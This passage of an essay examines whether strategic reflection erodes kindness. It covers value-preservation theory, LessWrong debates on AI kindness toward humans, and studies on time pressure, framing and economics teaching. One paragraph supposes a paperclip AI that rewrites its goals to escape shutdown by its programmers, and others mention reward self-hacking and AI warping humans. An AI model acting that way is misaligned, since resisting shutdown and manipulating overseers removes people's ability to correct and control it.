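| **Realistic** | By today's values, foreseeing that the pill would make her keep the wood | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **Ignorant** | By today's values, assuming that she would give in any case | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Hedonistic** | By whatever values she would have tomorrow | 1.8 | 2 |

A realistic Ana refuses the pill. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent changes itself only in ways that leave its actual choices optimal by its original values. It might rewrite its code to run faster, but it wouldn't adopt a goal that made it act worse by those values. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its values and may lose them by accident. A hedonistic agent wants to change them, and if it can choose any values, it will adopt ones that give every outcome the top score. Everitt and colleagues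 imagine a chess machine that uses a bug in its interface to make itself perfectly satisfied, however badly it plays.

People can make both mistakes. Someone who thinks "I'd be happier if I didn't mind about Ben" is evaluating the change as a hedonistic agent would. The students Amadae worries about, who learn to think like *Homo strategicus*, are closer to the ignorant agent. A student may practise ignoring other people's interests for years because the exercises require it, without asking how this will change her. The theorem covers only changes that an agent foresees and chooses, so it doesn't rule out this kind of change.

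It also holds for any values at all. A selfish Mira would refuse a pill that made her kind, unless being kind would pay.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) think the argument goes too far. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they deny that an agent is irrational if it abandons a goal. Practical rationality, in their narrow sense, requires people to take the means to the goals they have. Before Ana takes the pill, she hasn't yet failed to feed anyone. Afterwards, feeding strangers is no longer her goal, so she isn't failing to take the means to a goal she has.

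In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall when she makes that decision and knows she won't get one. The critic argued that she is irrational at that moment, because she must keep the goal to achieve it.

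The critic's answer is especially plausible for care. Ana wants Ben to eat, and he will be hungry tomorrow whether or not she still cares. In any case, Southan said in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that the argument doesn't predict what agents will do. Even if he and his co-authors are right, they have given Ana no reason to take the pill.

### When other people can see the kindness

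The theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that the changes an agent makes to itself affect the world only through its actions. At the campsite, this means that Ben either can't tell how kind Ana is or doesn't react to it. Gauthier's case for choosing a cooperative disposition depends on people being able to tell how cooperative others are.

Suppose everyone can see how Ana is disposed to act. Some campers always give, some never give, and opportunists give only if Ana would otherwise keep her wood. The table shows what each of three policies is worth to Ana per game, at her current *K* of 0.8.

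| The other camper | Ana gives to everyone | Ana gives only to those who give | Ana never gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives regardless** | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **Opportunist** | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| **Never gives** | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

She can tolerate being exploited because she also values the exploiter's gain. But if she gives unconditionally, the opportunists keep their rice, which they would have left for someone who insisted on an exchange. If she makes her giving conditional, she gains 1.2 with each opportunist and loses 0.6 with each camper who never gives. By her present values, she should therefore do so if there are more than half as many opportunists as people who never give. Visible kindness may also attract more opportunists to the campsite, which strengthens the case for conditional giving.

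But she can't just announce the new policy, because her fixed *K* makes her give unconditionally, and an opportunist who can read her knows it. To make the condition credible, she may have to change what she wants and become more like Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's reciprocators. Her kindness can therefore give her a reason to replace it with a more guarded kindness. It doesn't give her a reason to defect here, since never giving is worse than giving to everyone by 0.6 in every row.

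Caring about others also exposes an agent to blackmail. If a thief threatens to slash Ben's ten-dollar tent, Ana might pay up to eight dollars to prevent it, and Mira nothing. Ana's concern for Ben then gives her a reason to become someone who visibly ignores threats. Omohundro allowed a similar exception for conflicts, in which an agent might add a desire for costly revenge to its goals and reveal it as a deterrent. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a friendlier example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it.

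Outside pressure can push values in any direction. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines a superintelligent machine that can read a paperclip maximizer's code and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximizer's own goal gives it a reason to stop caring about paperclips. Similarly, someone with enough power over Ana's friends could demand that she stop caring about them, and she might agree for their sake.

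An agent's values can also change from selfish to caring. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) discusses agents that alter their values because others can see those values. Suppose a machine wants only paperclips, and its programmers are about to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It does this purely to get more paperclips, but afterwards it has a reason of its own to help them. Once the danger has passed, it will use its new values to judge whether to change back, and it will probably refuse.

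*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* concludes that reflective machines would rarely or never change their final goals except in special game-theoretic situations. For people, though, such situations are common, because friends, employers and strangers constantly react to what they think someone is like. The value-preservation argument is therefore a good reason to expect kind people not to choose indifference, but a much weaker reason to expect them to stay unconditionally kind.

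### Changes in what kindness means

Ana can judge the pill by her present values only if those values give a clear answer. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the LessWrong forum, doubts that kindness is definite enough to give one under very long reflection. He and Christiano argued about this in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, while discussing whether a powerful AI might care about people just enough to spare them.

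Habryka expected the concept of kindness to break down when an agent thinks about it for a long time and has enormous power to act on its conclusions. An agent might start out wanting to help whoever is around, then decide that favouring minds that already exist is an arbitrary bias towards the status quo, and extend its concern to every mind that could exist. It might then see no particular reason to spend resources on present people rather than on new minds that seemed more deserving. Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would end up giving no special consideration to beings that happened to be alive in 2022. He compared the change to losing belief in the gods of the sky, after which people stop caring what those gods want without feeling that they have become callous.

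Christiano took this to be mainly a claim about what humans would do if they thought for longer, and he doubted that they would collectively "stamp out 99% of their kindness to existing agents." Habryka answered that he was making a different point. He thought the concept of kindness could change in thousands of ways depending on where an agent started, and that he would dislike many of the results, perhaps including those that other humans reached.

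This threat differs from the one game theory poses. Giving is worth *Kb* − *c* to Ana, where *b* is the benefit to Ben and *c* is her cost. A strategic argument against kindness would have to give her a reason to lower *K*, whereas Habryka's worry is mostly about *b*. Suppose she comes to believe that Ben's true interests are whatever he would want after years of thought, and that firewood does this wiser Ben only 1 unit of good. She still cares about Ben as much as before, with *K* at 0.8, but giving is now worth −0.2, so she keeps the wood. She may even feel that she understands kindness better. Any revision that reduces the benefit below 1.25 has the same effect on her choice.

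Another participant replied that agents won't undergo a process if they can predict that its result would horrify them, so a machine with anything like kindness would steer its own reflection towards something recognisably kind. This is the value-preservation argument again, and it depends on the same foresight that Everitt and colleagues require of a realistic agent. Ana would refuse a course of study if she knew it would end with Ben going hungry. But if each revision to her values seems small and reasonable, she may not foresee where they lead.

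Habryka's own answer was that the process needn't horrify the agent, though it would horrify him, because the agent wouldn't share his assumptions about ethics or about how to reflect. He pointed to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, some of whom have come to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter. The reasoning that led them there horrifies him, but it didn't horrify them. He thus concedes that an agent may keep something it would call kindness, though Ben might not recognise it as kindness.

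One commenter suggested tying the concept to the other person's judgement. Doing right by an alien would then mean doing what the alien would count as doing right by it, which includes respecting its way of reflecting. If in doubt, one can leave the alien alone. Ana would have to ask Ben about the firewood, and she couldn't revise *b* without him. This seems a good safeguard, but it works only if the commitment to asking also survives reflection.

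Christiano also said that human kindness is hard to tell apart from decision-theoretic reasoning such as "our positions could have been reversed, so what would I want them to do?" He thought the distinction mattered little to his argument, except that nobody should count the same reason twice. But it matters a good deal for whether kindness lasts. If Ana gives only because she thinks of cooperation as a policy that might have benefited her, she is more like Mira than she looks, and might stop if she became convinced that her choice had no bearing on how anyone would treat her. She would go on giving if she cares about Ben.

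The evidence each side needs depends on the threat being considered. Someone who thinks that strategic reflection destroys care must show more than that defection is advantageous. They need a case in which becoming indifferent serves the agent's present values, or evidence that real agents misjudge such changes. Someone who expects care to survive must show that the agent cares in the first place and can foresee what would make it stop caring.

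To support his argument about changed concepts, Habryka would have to show that reflection usually leads away from what existing people want for themselves, not just that it can lead almost anywhere. Christiano would have to show that some core of kindness, such as asking people what they want, survives most revisions of those concepts. Neither can point to anyone who has reflected for as long, or with as much power, as they imagine. I find Christiano's view of ordinary people more plausible, but it gives little assurance about minds that start out different from them.

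### Very small degrees of kindness

Most of the discussion concerned amounts of kindness far below Ana's. An agent with a galaxy's resources could use a tiny fraction of them to make humanity comfortable, so Christiano asked whether AI systems would care even one part in a trillion about weaker creatures. He estimated that humans would collectively use much more than a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of any weak agents that existed. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, but he thought it strange to be confident that machines would be a million times less kind.

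Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that might explain our kindness, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the list. He thought that if many separate factors each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have some of them, or different ones with a similar effect. He also argued that competition would hardly select against an amount of kindness that takes almost no resources. He conceded that if developers trained a system for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap, the kindness would eventually disappear.

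Soares doubted that humans are kind in the relevant sense. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same five dollars could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He suspected that most ways of caring about weak agents would turn out badly for them. For example, a machine might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves. Christiano replied that ordinary people who saw that their help was unwelcome would try something else. Soares moved somewhat towards Christiano's view, and gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an unfriendly AI would keep existing humans around and warp them instead of killing them.

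Another commenter loathed factory farming and would have spent a large part of their own resources to end it, but wouldn't have minded a future without chickens. Someone can care about a group's welfare without wanting the group to continue.

A further objection was that a machine with a trillionth part of kindness might also have a trillionth part of spite, or enjoy exercising power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and argued only against the claim that it would be indifferent to them. If such a machine preserved its values through reflection, it would keep the spite along with the kindness.

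## Laboratory experiments on deliberation and cooperation in people

People in laboratory experiments usually have less than a minute to decide, whereas Ana and Mira had a whole winter to think about their conduct. The experimenter randomly assigns participants either to decide quickly or to wait before choosing in some version of the prisoner's dilemma, and pays everyone according to their choices. All of these studies, like the laboratory experiments on framing and repeated play, measure what people do in a single session, not lasting dispositions or care.

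### Cooperation as a habit

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, asked whether people are selfish by default and cooperate only through self-control, or cooperate by default until they think about what would earn them more. In ten studies with economic games, people who decided faster tended to cooperate more. Because fast deciders may differ from slow ones in many other ways, Rand and colleagues randomly assigned time limits in two of the studies.

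One of these two tested university students in a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Four strangers get $4 each and choose how much to contribute to a common project. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each leaves with $8. If one player keeps the $4 while the others contribute everything, that player leaves with $10 and the others with $6 each. Each dollar contributed therefore costs the contributor 50 cents and gives the other three a total of $1.50. A selfish player should contribute nothing, but a player whose kindness weight *K* is above 1/3 should contribute everything.

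Some students had 10 seconds to decide how much money to contribute, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds before deciding. Among those who followed these instructions, the hurried students contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money, or about 61 cents more.

Rand and his colleagues explain such results with the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people learn rules of thumb from daily life, where they often deal with the same people again and others can punish a cheat. Cooperating is usually in their interest there, so many people come to do it without thinking. They carry the habit into the laboratory, where they will never find out who their partners were. If they stop to think, they notice that cooperating is no longer in their interest and choose differently. People whose daily lives have rewarded selfishness should have selfish habits instead, and thinking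 will not change what they do. The hypothesis therefore predicts that hurrying a group with both kinds of people will raise its average level of cooperation.

Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, generalizes the idea. When people act on intuition, they play a Nash equilibrium of the game's real-life counterpart, which may be a repeated game with somewhat different payoffs. When they deliberate, they play an equilibrium of the game they are actually playing. For Ana and Ben, the real-life counterpart of their single night might be a summer of meetings, in which exchanging goods can be an equilibrium.

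If this is right, a camper who gives without thinking may be more like Mira than Ana, because she gives out of a habit she learned because giving benefited her. Reflection may stop her giving on a night when it wouldn't benefit her, but it needn't reduce her care for Ben, because her giving didn't depend on care. The hypothesis also assumes that deliberation always favours self-interest. Ana, with her *K* of 0.8, would give however long she thought about it. The more participants are like her, the less difference hurrying them will make.

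The hypothesis predicts that deliberation will reduce cooperation only where cooperating is against a player's interest. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) tested this with a meta-analysis that pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. In games where cooperating was against a player's interest, players cooperated 17.3% more in relative terms (about 6 percentage points) when experimenters encouraged intuition rather than deliberation. In games where cooperating could be in a player's interest, there was no significant difference.

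### People who miss the time limit

The 15-point gap in the student experiment excludes everyone who broke the time limit, as about half of the hurried participants in the 2012 studies did. With all the students included, the hurried group contributed 49.4% of its money and the other group 40.8%. The 95% confidence interval for that 8.6-point difference runs from −1.8 to 19.0, so the experiment alone cannot rule out that hurrying had no effect.

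Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories across 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Every laboratory registered its plans in advance. Rand advised on the design, and the laboratories added a clock to the screen at his suggestion. Even so, 65.9% of the participants told to hurry took too long, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon.

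The table shows how many percentage points more the hurried group contributed, with and without the people who broke the limits.

| | Everyone | Only those who kept to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Student experiment of 2012** | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| **Time-pressure studies in Rand's meta-analysis** | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| **Replication in 21 laboratories** | −0.4 | 10.4 |

The second column can show a gap even if hurrying has no effect. Suppose half of all campers decide quickly and 70% of them give, while the other half decide slowly and 50% of them give, whether or not anyone hurries them. Then 60% will give in both the hurried group and the waiting group. If everyone who misses the limit is dropped, only quick deciders remain in the hurried group, so its rate rises to 70%. The waiting group still contains both kinds and stays at 60%, which leaves a gap of 10 points even though nobody changed their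 choice.

Defenders of the exclusions reasonably reply that someone who takes 20 seconds over a decision has not acted on intuition, so including such people dilutes the effect. But the replication limits how much dilution can explain. In the hurried group 34.1% decided within 10 seconds, compared with 7.5% in the waiting group, a difference of about 27 points. If deciding that fast raised a person's contribution by 10.4 points, and hurrying had no effect on anyone else, the full groups should have differed by about 2.8 points. The confidence interval for the difference between the full groups runs from −2.6 to 1.9, which excludes 2.8 but, on the same assumptions, allows an effect of up to 7 points on the people who did hurry.

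Bouwmeester and colleagues argue that if time pressure really caused the 10-point gap, it must also have had a strong opposite effect on the hurried people who missed the limit, as though being told to hurry had made them deliberate more than the people who had to wait. They find it simpler to conclude that the exclusions created the gap.

Both groups in the replication also decided quite quickly. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried participants took between 11 and 16 seconds on average and the others between 22 and 34. The study is therefore good evidence that another fifteen seconds or so of thought makes little difference to how much people give, but much weaker evidence about what someone would give after an afternoon thinking about the dominance argument.

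### People who misunderstand the game

A selfish player will contribute if they wrongly believe that contributing earns them more. If hurrying leaves more people with that belief, it will raise contributions, but the increase will not be evidence of a cooperative intuition.

Such mistakes are common. After choosing, participants answered two questions about which contribution would earn the most for themselves (nothing) and which would earn the most for the group (everything). In the online time-limit study from 2012, 45.6% got at least one question wrong, as did 35.9% in the replication. Bouwmeester and colleagues found no effect of time pressure when they kept only participants who answered both correctly. But everyone had unlimited time for the questions, so some hurried participants may have understood the game only after choosing.

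Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, tried to solve both problems. Their 935 British participants practised with the on-screen slider before they saw the game, and lost money if they broke the time limit, which brought high compliance in both groups. Isler and colleagues also randomly assigned time limits to the comprehension questions to measure how well people understood the game under time pressure. They compared the usual short instructions with a longer, more analytical version and an interactive tool.

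They found that time pressure increased cooperation and that misunderstanding did not explain the effect. They describe this as the first independent evidence of the effect. Rand's meta-analysis had included 12 time-limit studies by unaffiliated groups, none of which found that time pressure increased cooperation. The new experiment is a better test than the original, but one positive result from an online game with a stake of 40 pence cannot settle the question when there are so many null results.

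### Other ways to make people rely on intuition

Besides setting time limits, experimenters may try to reduce deliberation by asking participants to remember a string of digits while choosing, on the theory that this leaves less mental capacity for it. They may also tire participants beforehand with a task that takes self-control, or ask them to trust their intuition or recall an occasion when it served them well.

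Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, pooled 82 experiments of all these kinds, with 29,315 participants, including those who had not followed the instructions. On average, encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points. But without the six experiments that told people to rely on their hearts, or on emotion rather than reason, the estimate falls to 1 percentage point and is no longer statistically significant. A single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

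They also checked whether effects were larger in experiments with better compliance, as they should be if participants who ignored the timing instructions had masked a real effect. They found no clear relationship. This counts against blaming most of the null results on noncompliance, though it doesn't explain away the positive result Isler and colleagues obtained.

The six emotional experiments are hard to interpret. Capraro warns that explicit prompts may lead people to do what they think the "intuitive" choice is supposed to be. Someone who reads "follow your heart" can easily guess that a generous answer would fit. The prompt might also have a real effect by moving people from abstract to object-level reasoning. If it makes Ana think about Ben's breakfast, she may give more without thinking any less. Neither explanation supports the social heuristics hypothesis, which is about habit and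 doesn't give emotion a special role.

Capraro lists weaknesses in the other methods too. Participants under time pressure can usually think as long as they like on the instruction screen before the clock starts. Remembering digits may interfere with playing the game. The tiring tasks assume that self-control runs out with use, which psychologists disagree about. An experiment that finds no effect may therefore have failed to change how people were thinking.

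In 2024 Capraro published an expanded version of the review, with a meta-analysis covering cooperation, altruism, honesty and other social choices. He attributes intuitive behaviour to internalized heuristics for self-preservation, such as avoiding harm to oneself and disliking getting a smaller share than others. Those intuitions could lead to either choice in a prisoner's dilemma, since a camper acting without thinking may give for fear of retaliation or keep for fear of exploitation.

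An average effect near zero might also hide opposite effects on different people, if intuition makes kind people give more and selfish people give less. Deliberation would then make the kinder people less cooperative even though the average hardly moves. Landes, Howe and Kashima (2021), in *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation*, cite four studies suggesting that only people who already care about others' payoffs cooperate intuitively.

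### Giving with no strategic reason

Dictator games and charitable donations come closer to testing whether people care about others. Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020), in *Altruism, fast and slow?*, pooled 60 such experiments with 12,574 participants. Encouraging intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.070 to 0.041), a negligible reduction. Giving fell in 57% of the experiments and rose in the rest. Only 13 results differed significantly from zero, eight towards less giving and five towards more.

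Fromell and colleagues tested whether intuition might make some groups more generous and others less. An earlier meta-analysis had concluded that intuition makes women, but not men, more generous. With more data, they found no significant difference between women and men. The size of the stakes didn't explain the mixed results either, and it was unclear whether giving money or taking it makes a difference.

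Fromell and colleagues then ran an experiment that should work even if intuition is generous in some people and selfish in others. If Ana's intuition and her deliberation disagree about the firewood, in either direction, she has to use willpower to settle the conflict. Choosing between their own interests and someone else's should therefore leave people with less willpower. The experiment found no sign that it did. The test relies on the disputed idea that willpower runs down with use, so it is weaker evidence than the meta-analysis. Together, though, the results don't support the fear that deliberation makes people less generous.

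### Changing the description or the mindset

Some experimenters vary what people are likely to think about instead of how long they have to think. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross asked dormitory advisers at Stanford to pick out students who seemed especially likely to cooperate or to defect. These students then played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some were told it was the "Community Game" and others that it was the "Wall Street Game", but the payoffs were the same for both groups.

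"The Name of the Game" (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports an experiment in which Stanford students played the same prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. About two thirds of those who were told it was the "Community Game" cooperated in the first round, compared with about one third of those who were told it was the "Wall Street Game". The name affected the students' choices far more than their reputations did, and their dormitory advisers' opinions of them predicted almost nothing about who would cooperate. A similar experiment with Israeli air force trainees gave similar results.

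Changing a game's name could affect how much players care about each other or what they expect each other to do. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) separated these possibilities in *Social framing effects*. They too found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when one player moved after seeing the other's choice, and when only one player controlled their own move. If the word "community" had made people kinder, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too. The researchers concluded that the name works mainly by changing players' expectations.

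This fits Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model of reciprocal kindness, in which mutual giving and mutual keeping can both be equilibria. Suppose Ana and Ben both like to return kindness. If their campsite calls its sharing arrangement "the Community Shelf", each may expect the other to give, and so both will give. If the campsite calls it "the Trading Post", each may expect the other to keep, and so Ana will keep her firewood even though she cares about Ben just as much.

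Wang, Zhong and Murnighan looked for a change that doesn't depend on expectations. In *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset* (2014), they gave some people a task that required calculation and others a comparable task that didn't. Everyone then played either a dictator game or an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse. People who had done the calculation task tended to be more selfish in the dictator game and more willing to deceive the other player in the ultimatum game.

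Expectations can't easily explain the result in the dictator game, because the other person makes no decision. The calculations also contained no argument for selfishness. They may have encouraged people to treat the next task as another sum and pay less attention to who would get the money. If so, what people think about may matter more than how long they think, and studying payoff tables could reduce kindness in the same way.

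There is much less evidence for this than for the effect of time pressure, which also looked convincing until many laboratories tried to replicate it. The selfishness also appeared within minutes of the task, so it could be a temporary shift in attention that doesn't change people's disposition to cooperate or how much they care about others.

### Reasoning in repeated games

When players are likely to meet again, a selfish person may do best by cooperating, and better reasoning could help them see this. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, tested this idea with 256 people in 90-minute sessions at the University of Nottingham.

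The researchers first measured how consistently each person made choices. In 25 problems, participants divided a budget of points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to be the one. Points usually cost more in one account than in the other, and the prices changed from problem to problem. Participants contradicted themselves if they chose one division when they could have afforded a second, and later chose the second when they could have afforded the first with points to spare. Putting more points into the more expensive account was also a mistake, because both accounts were equally likely to pay. The researchers scored people from 0 to 1 according to how serious these mistakes were.

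Economists call this a measure of rationality, though a kind person could in principle score as highly as a selfish one.

Participants then played 30 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against people from the same quarter of the scores, without being told about the grouping. In each round, two cooperators got 48 units each and two defectors got 25 each. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator got 12 and the defector got 50. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. If a partner follows grim trigger and the chance of another round is *p*, cooperating is worth 48/(1 − *p*) and defecting is worth 50 + 25*p*/(1 − *p*), so a selfish player should cooperate if *p* is at least 0.08. At 0.75, players could gain a lot from cooperation if they managed to establish it.

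The most consistent quarter of participants ended up cooperating nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for everyone else. Over the whole session, they cooperated about 21 percentage points more often and earned about 5 units more per round. They were no more cooperative than the others in the first round, which suggests that they learned to cooperate with one another during the session rather than arriving with kinder intentions.

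Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues think the main reason is that consistent people make fewer errors. They distinguish two kinds: a player following tit for tat might lose track of what the strategy now requires, or might know that it requires cooperation and defect anyway. People who scored higher on an intelligence test made fewer errors of the first kind, while those who made more consistent choices made fewer of the second.

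Small differences in how often people slip can matter a lot under grim trigger, because a single slip ends the exchange for good, even if both players wanted it to continue. Suppose two campers both follow grim trigger and meet for four nights, the average length of a game when *p* is 0.75. If each has a 5% chance of keeping by mistake on any night, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them slips. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one slip falls to 8%.

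The study can't show that making people more consistent would make them more cooperative, because it didn't randomly assign consistency. Consistent people also played only with each other, so part of their success came from having reliable partners. They might have cooperated much less in a mixed group.

### Playing against a known strategy

When people play against each other, it is hard to tell whether someone who defects has reasoned badly or expects their partner to defect. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that uncertainty by having people play against a computer. They told participants that it followed grim trigger and explained exactly how that strategy works. With their payoffs, a selfish player should always cooperate if the chance of another round is above 1/2 and always defect if it is below, as in the campers' game.

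Participants took some account of the chance of another round. In the main experiment, 10% of students cooperated in the first round when that chance was 10%, and 76% did when it was 70%. But hardly anyone followed the best policy throughout. In two groups of students and one of online workers, 1% to 3% of people made the right choice in every round, and 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time.

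Some of the mistakes might have looked like generosity or forgiveness if people had been playing with human partners instead of a computer. When there was a 10% chance of another round, 26% of the online workers still cooperated at the start, although cooperating throughout was worth about 83 points on average, defecting was worth about 123, and no other person benefited from their cooperation. Between 40% and 54% of each group also went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, although they knew that the computer would never cooperate again in that game.

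Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who don't fully understand the problem fall back on what usually works in similar situations outside the laboratory, which resembles the first half of the social heuristics hypothesis. In support, they found that more patient people were more likely to cooperate at the start, but only among those who scored lower on a cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist an obvious wrong answer. Higher scorers earned more and came closer to the best policy, which was to cooperate when that was more profitable and defect otherwise.

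Many participants also cooperated at first, then defected when they guessed that the game was about to end. The chance of another round never changed, so these guesses had no basis, yet participants followed this pattern more often as they gained experience.

This complicates the findings from Nottingham. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues build on the approach of earlier experiments, which treated a defection straight after mutual cooperation as a slip. Some of these defections may have been deliberate attempts to cheat in the last round. If so, the more consistent players may have cooperated longer partly because they were less tempted to guess when the game would end. However, Duffy and colleagues found some indication that people who scored high on the reflection test were more inclined to guess. Like Mira, those players cooperated while they thought it benefited them and watched for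 the final round.

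## What studying economics and game theory does to cooperation

Researchers can study economics students to test whether learning the arguments for defection has a lasting effect on cooperation. These students spend months or years learning why a rational player defects, and researchers can observe them long afterwards, sometimes outside any game. If they cooperate less than other students, their courses may have changed them (a teaching effect, which many authors call "indoctrination"), or less cooperative people may have chosen economics (a selection effect).

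A course could also reduce cooperation either by lowering Ana's kindness weight *K* or by persuading her that other people are selfish, without changing how much she cares about them. Suppose she is one of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's reciprocators, with a *Y* of 1. She then gives if she thinks Ben is at least 75% likely to give. If a course lowers her estimate from 80% to 60%, she stops giving, although she cares about returning kindness as much as before. If she instead had a fixed *K* of 0.8, the lower estimate would make no difference, because she would give whatever Ben did.

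### Comparisons between fields

Researchers had been studying how economics students differ from others since the 1960s, but the debate became much livelier after 1981, when Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published *Economists free ride, does anyone else?* In their public goods game, first-semester graduate students in economics contributed 20% of their money, compared with 42% for other participants, according to *Are Economic Majors “Indoctrinated” by Their Education?* (Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman, 2022). That comparison involved only 64 people, the two samples weren't strictly comparable, and another team failed to replicate the result. The rate of return on contributions also rose with the total, so even a kind student who expected the others to hold back had little reason to contribute.

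In 1993, Robert Frank, the economist who argued that emotions can serve as commitments, worked with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan to study how economics training affects cooperation. According to Etzioni's *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching* (2015), they found that economics majors defected significantly more often than other students in a prisoner's dilemma. Among other students, those further along in their education defected less, but economics students showed no such decline.

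Frank and his colleagues also asked students, at the start and end of a semester, how likely they would be to report a billing error in their favour or return a lost $100. By the end, about 38% of economics students had become less likely to report the error, compared with 23% of astronomy students. For the lost money, the figures were 27% and 10%. Students in an economics class whose teacher emphasised game theory were the most likely to become less honest in their answers.

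Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, repeated the survey in two economics classes, a biology class and a psychology class, each with at least 125 students. Only two answers changed significantly, even at the lenient 10% level, and they moved in opposite directions. Yezer and colleagues also obtained unpublished averages from the original survey, which showed that the class with the game-theory teacher had started out considerably more cooperative than the other economics class and so had more room to decline. Etzioni relies heavily on the comparison between those two classes but describes them as starting at similar levels.

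Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, tested whether beliefs about other people could explain the gap between fields. In the study, 165 students at a British university, 42 of them in economics, each played all three roles in a game. One player, the proposer, divides £12 with a receiver, who has no say. The third, a judge, then either accepts the division and earns £7, or gives up £2 of that to impose a different one.

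| | Economics students | Arts and science students |
|---|---|---|
| **Average offer** | £2.83 | £4.77 |
| **Offer they considered fair** | £5.06 | £5.30 |
| **Offer they expected to receive** | £2.88 | £4.09 |

The groups largely agreed about what was fair, and economics students were not significantly less likely to mention fairness when explaining their offers. But the economics students expected much less of other people, and Gerlach estimates that these expectations account for about 53% of the gap in offers.

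Nearly half of the gap must therefore come from something else. People may also base their expectations on what they would do themselves, so the expectations may explain less than they seem to. The judges' decisions are even harder to attribute to pessimism, because a judge has already seen the offer. When economics students saw an offer they considered unfair, 16% paid to change it, compared with 48% of arts students and 60% of science students. Gerlach argues that people feel less obliged to enforce a rule they expect others to break, but the economics students may just have cared less about the receiver.

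If learning the argument for defection makes people less cooperative, those who understand it best should contribute least. Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman tested this with 286 students at the University of Lodz in Poland. They asked each student how many of ten tokens, worth about €2.20 in all, to put into a common fund that the university would double and divide equally among the group. In a large group, a student loses almost one token for each token contributed, and the others gain almost two between them, so, like Ana, a student needs a *K* of about 1/2 to contribute.

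Economics students gave 47% of their tokens, and the others gave 63%. But the economics students' marks on exam questions about game theory barely correlated with what they gave. The correlation was −0.04 in the first year and −0.09 in the second, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. With only about a hundred students in each year, a modest relationship is still possible. Second-year students, who had taken more economics, gave 4.65 tokens on average, compared with 4.72 for first-year students.

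### A short lesson in the laboratory

Selection can't explain a difference if the experimenter decides at random who studies what. Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, randomly assigned students lessons short enough to fit into an hour-long session. At Santa Clara University in California, 276 students played several games for money, read a lesson on a screen and then played the games again.

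One lesson explained how people should play if everyone tries to maximise their own payment, and applied this to the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. A control lesson explained how economists describe games, without recommending how to play them. The table shows the averages before and after each lesson, with amounts out of $20.

| | Lesson on self-interested play (87 students) | Control lesson (100 students) |
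|---|---|---|
| **Defection in the prisoner's dilemma** | 59% → 82% | 63% → 74% |
| **Offer in the ultimatum game** | $8.76 → $4.70 | $8.37 → $7.76 |
| **Gift in the dictator game** | $4.89 → $3.10 | $5.07 → $4.72 |
| **Contribution to a public good** | $6.99 → $5.99 | $6.83 → $6.45 |

Defection rose by 12 percentage points more after the lesson on self-interest than after the control lesson. This difference was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.055), but it was significant among students who answered every question about the game correctly. The lesson had no significant effect on contributions to the public good.

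The drop in dictator-game gifts is more revealing, because the lesson didn't mention that game and the recipient makes no choice that the giver would need to predict. Reading about how people actually behave in such games had almost no effect on a third group of students. So learning some game theory made students less generous only when the lesson told them to assume self-interest.

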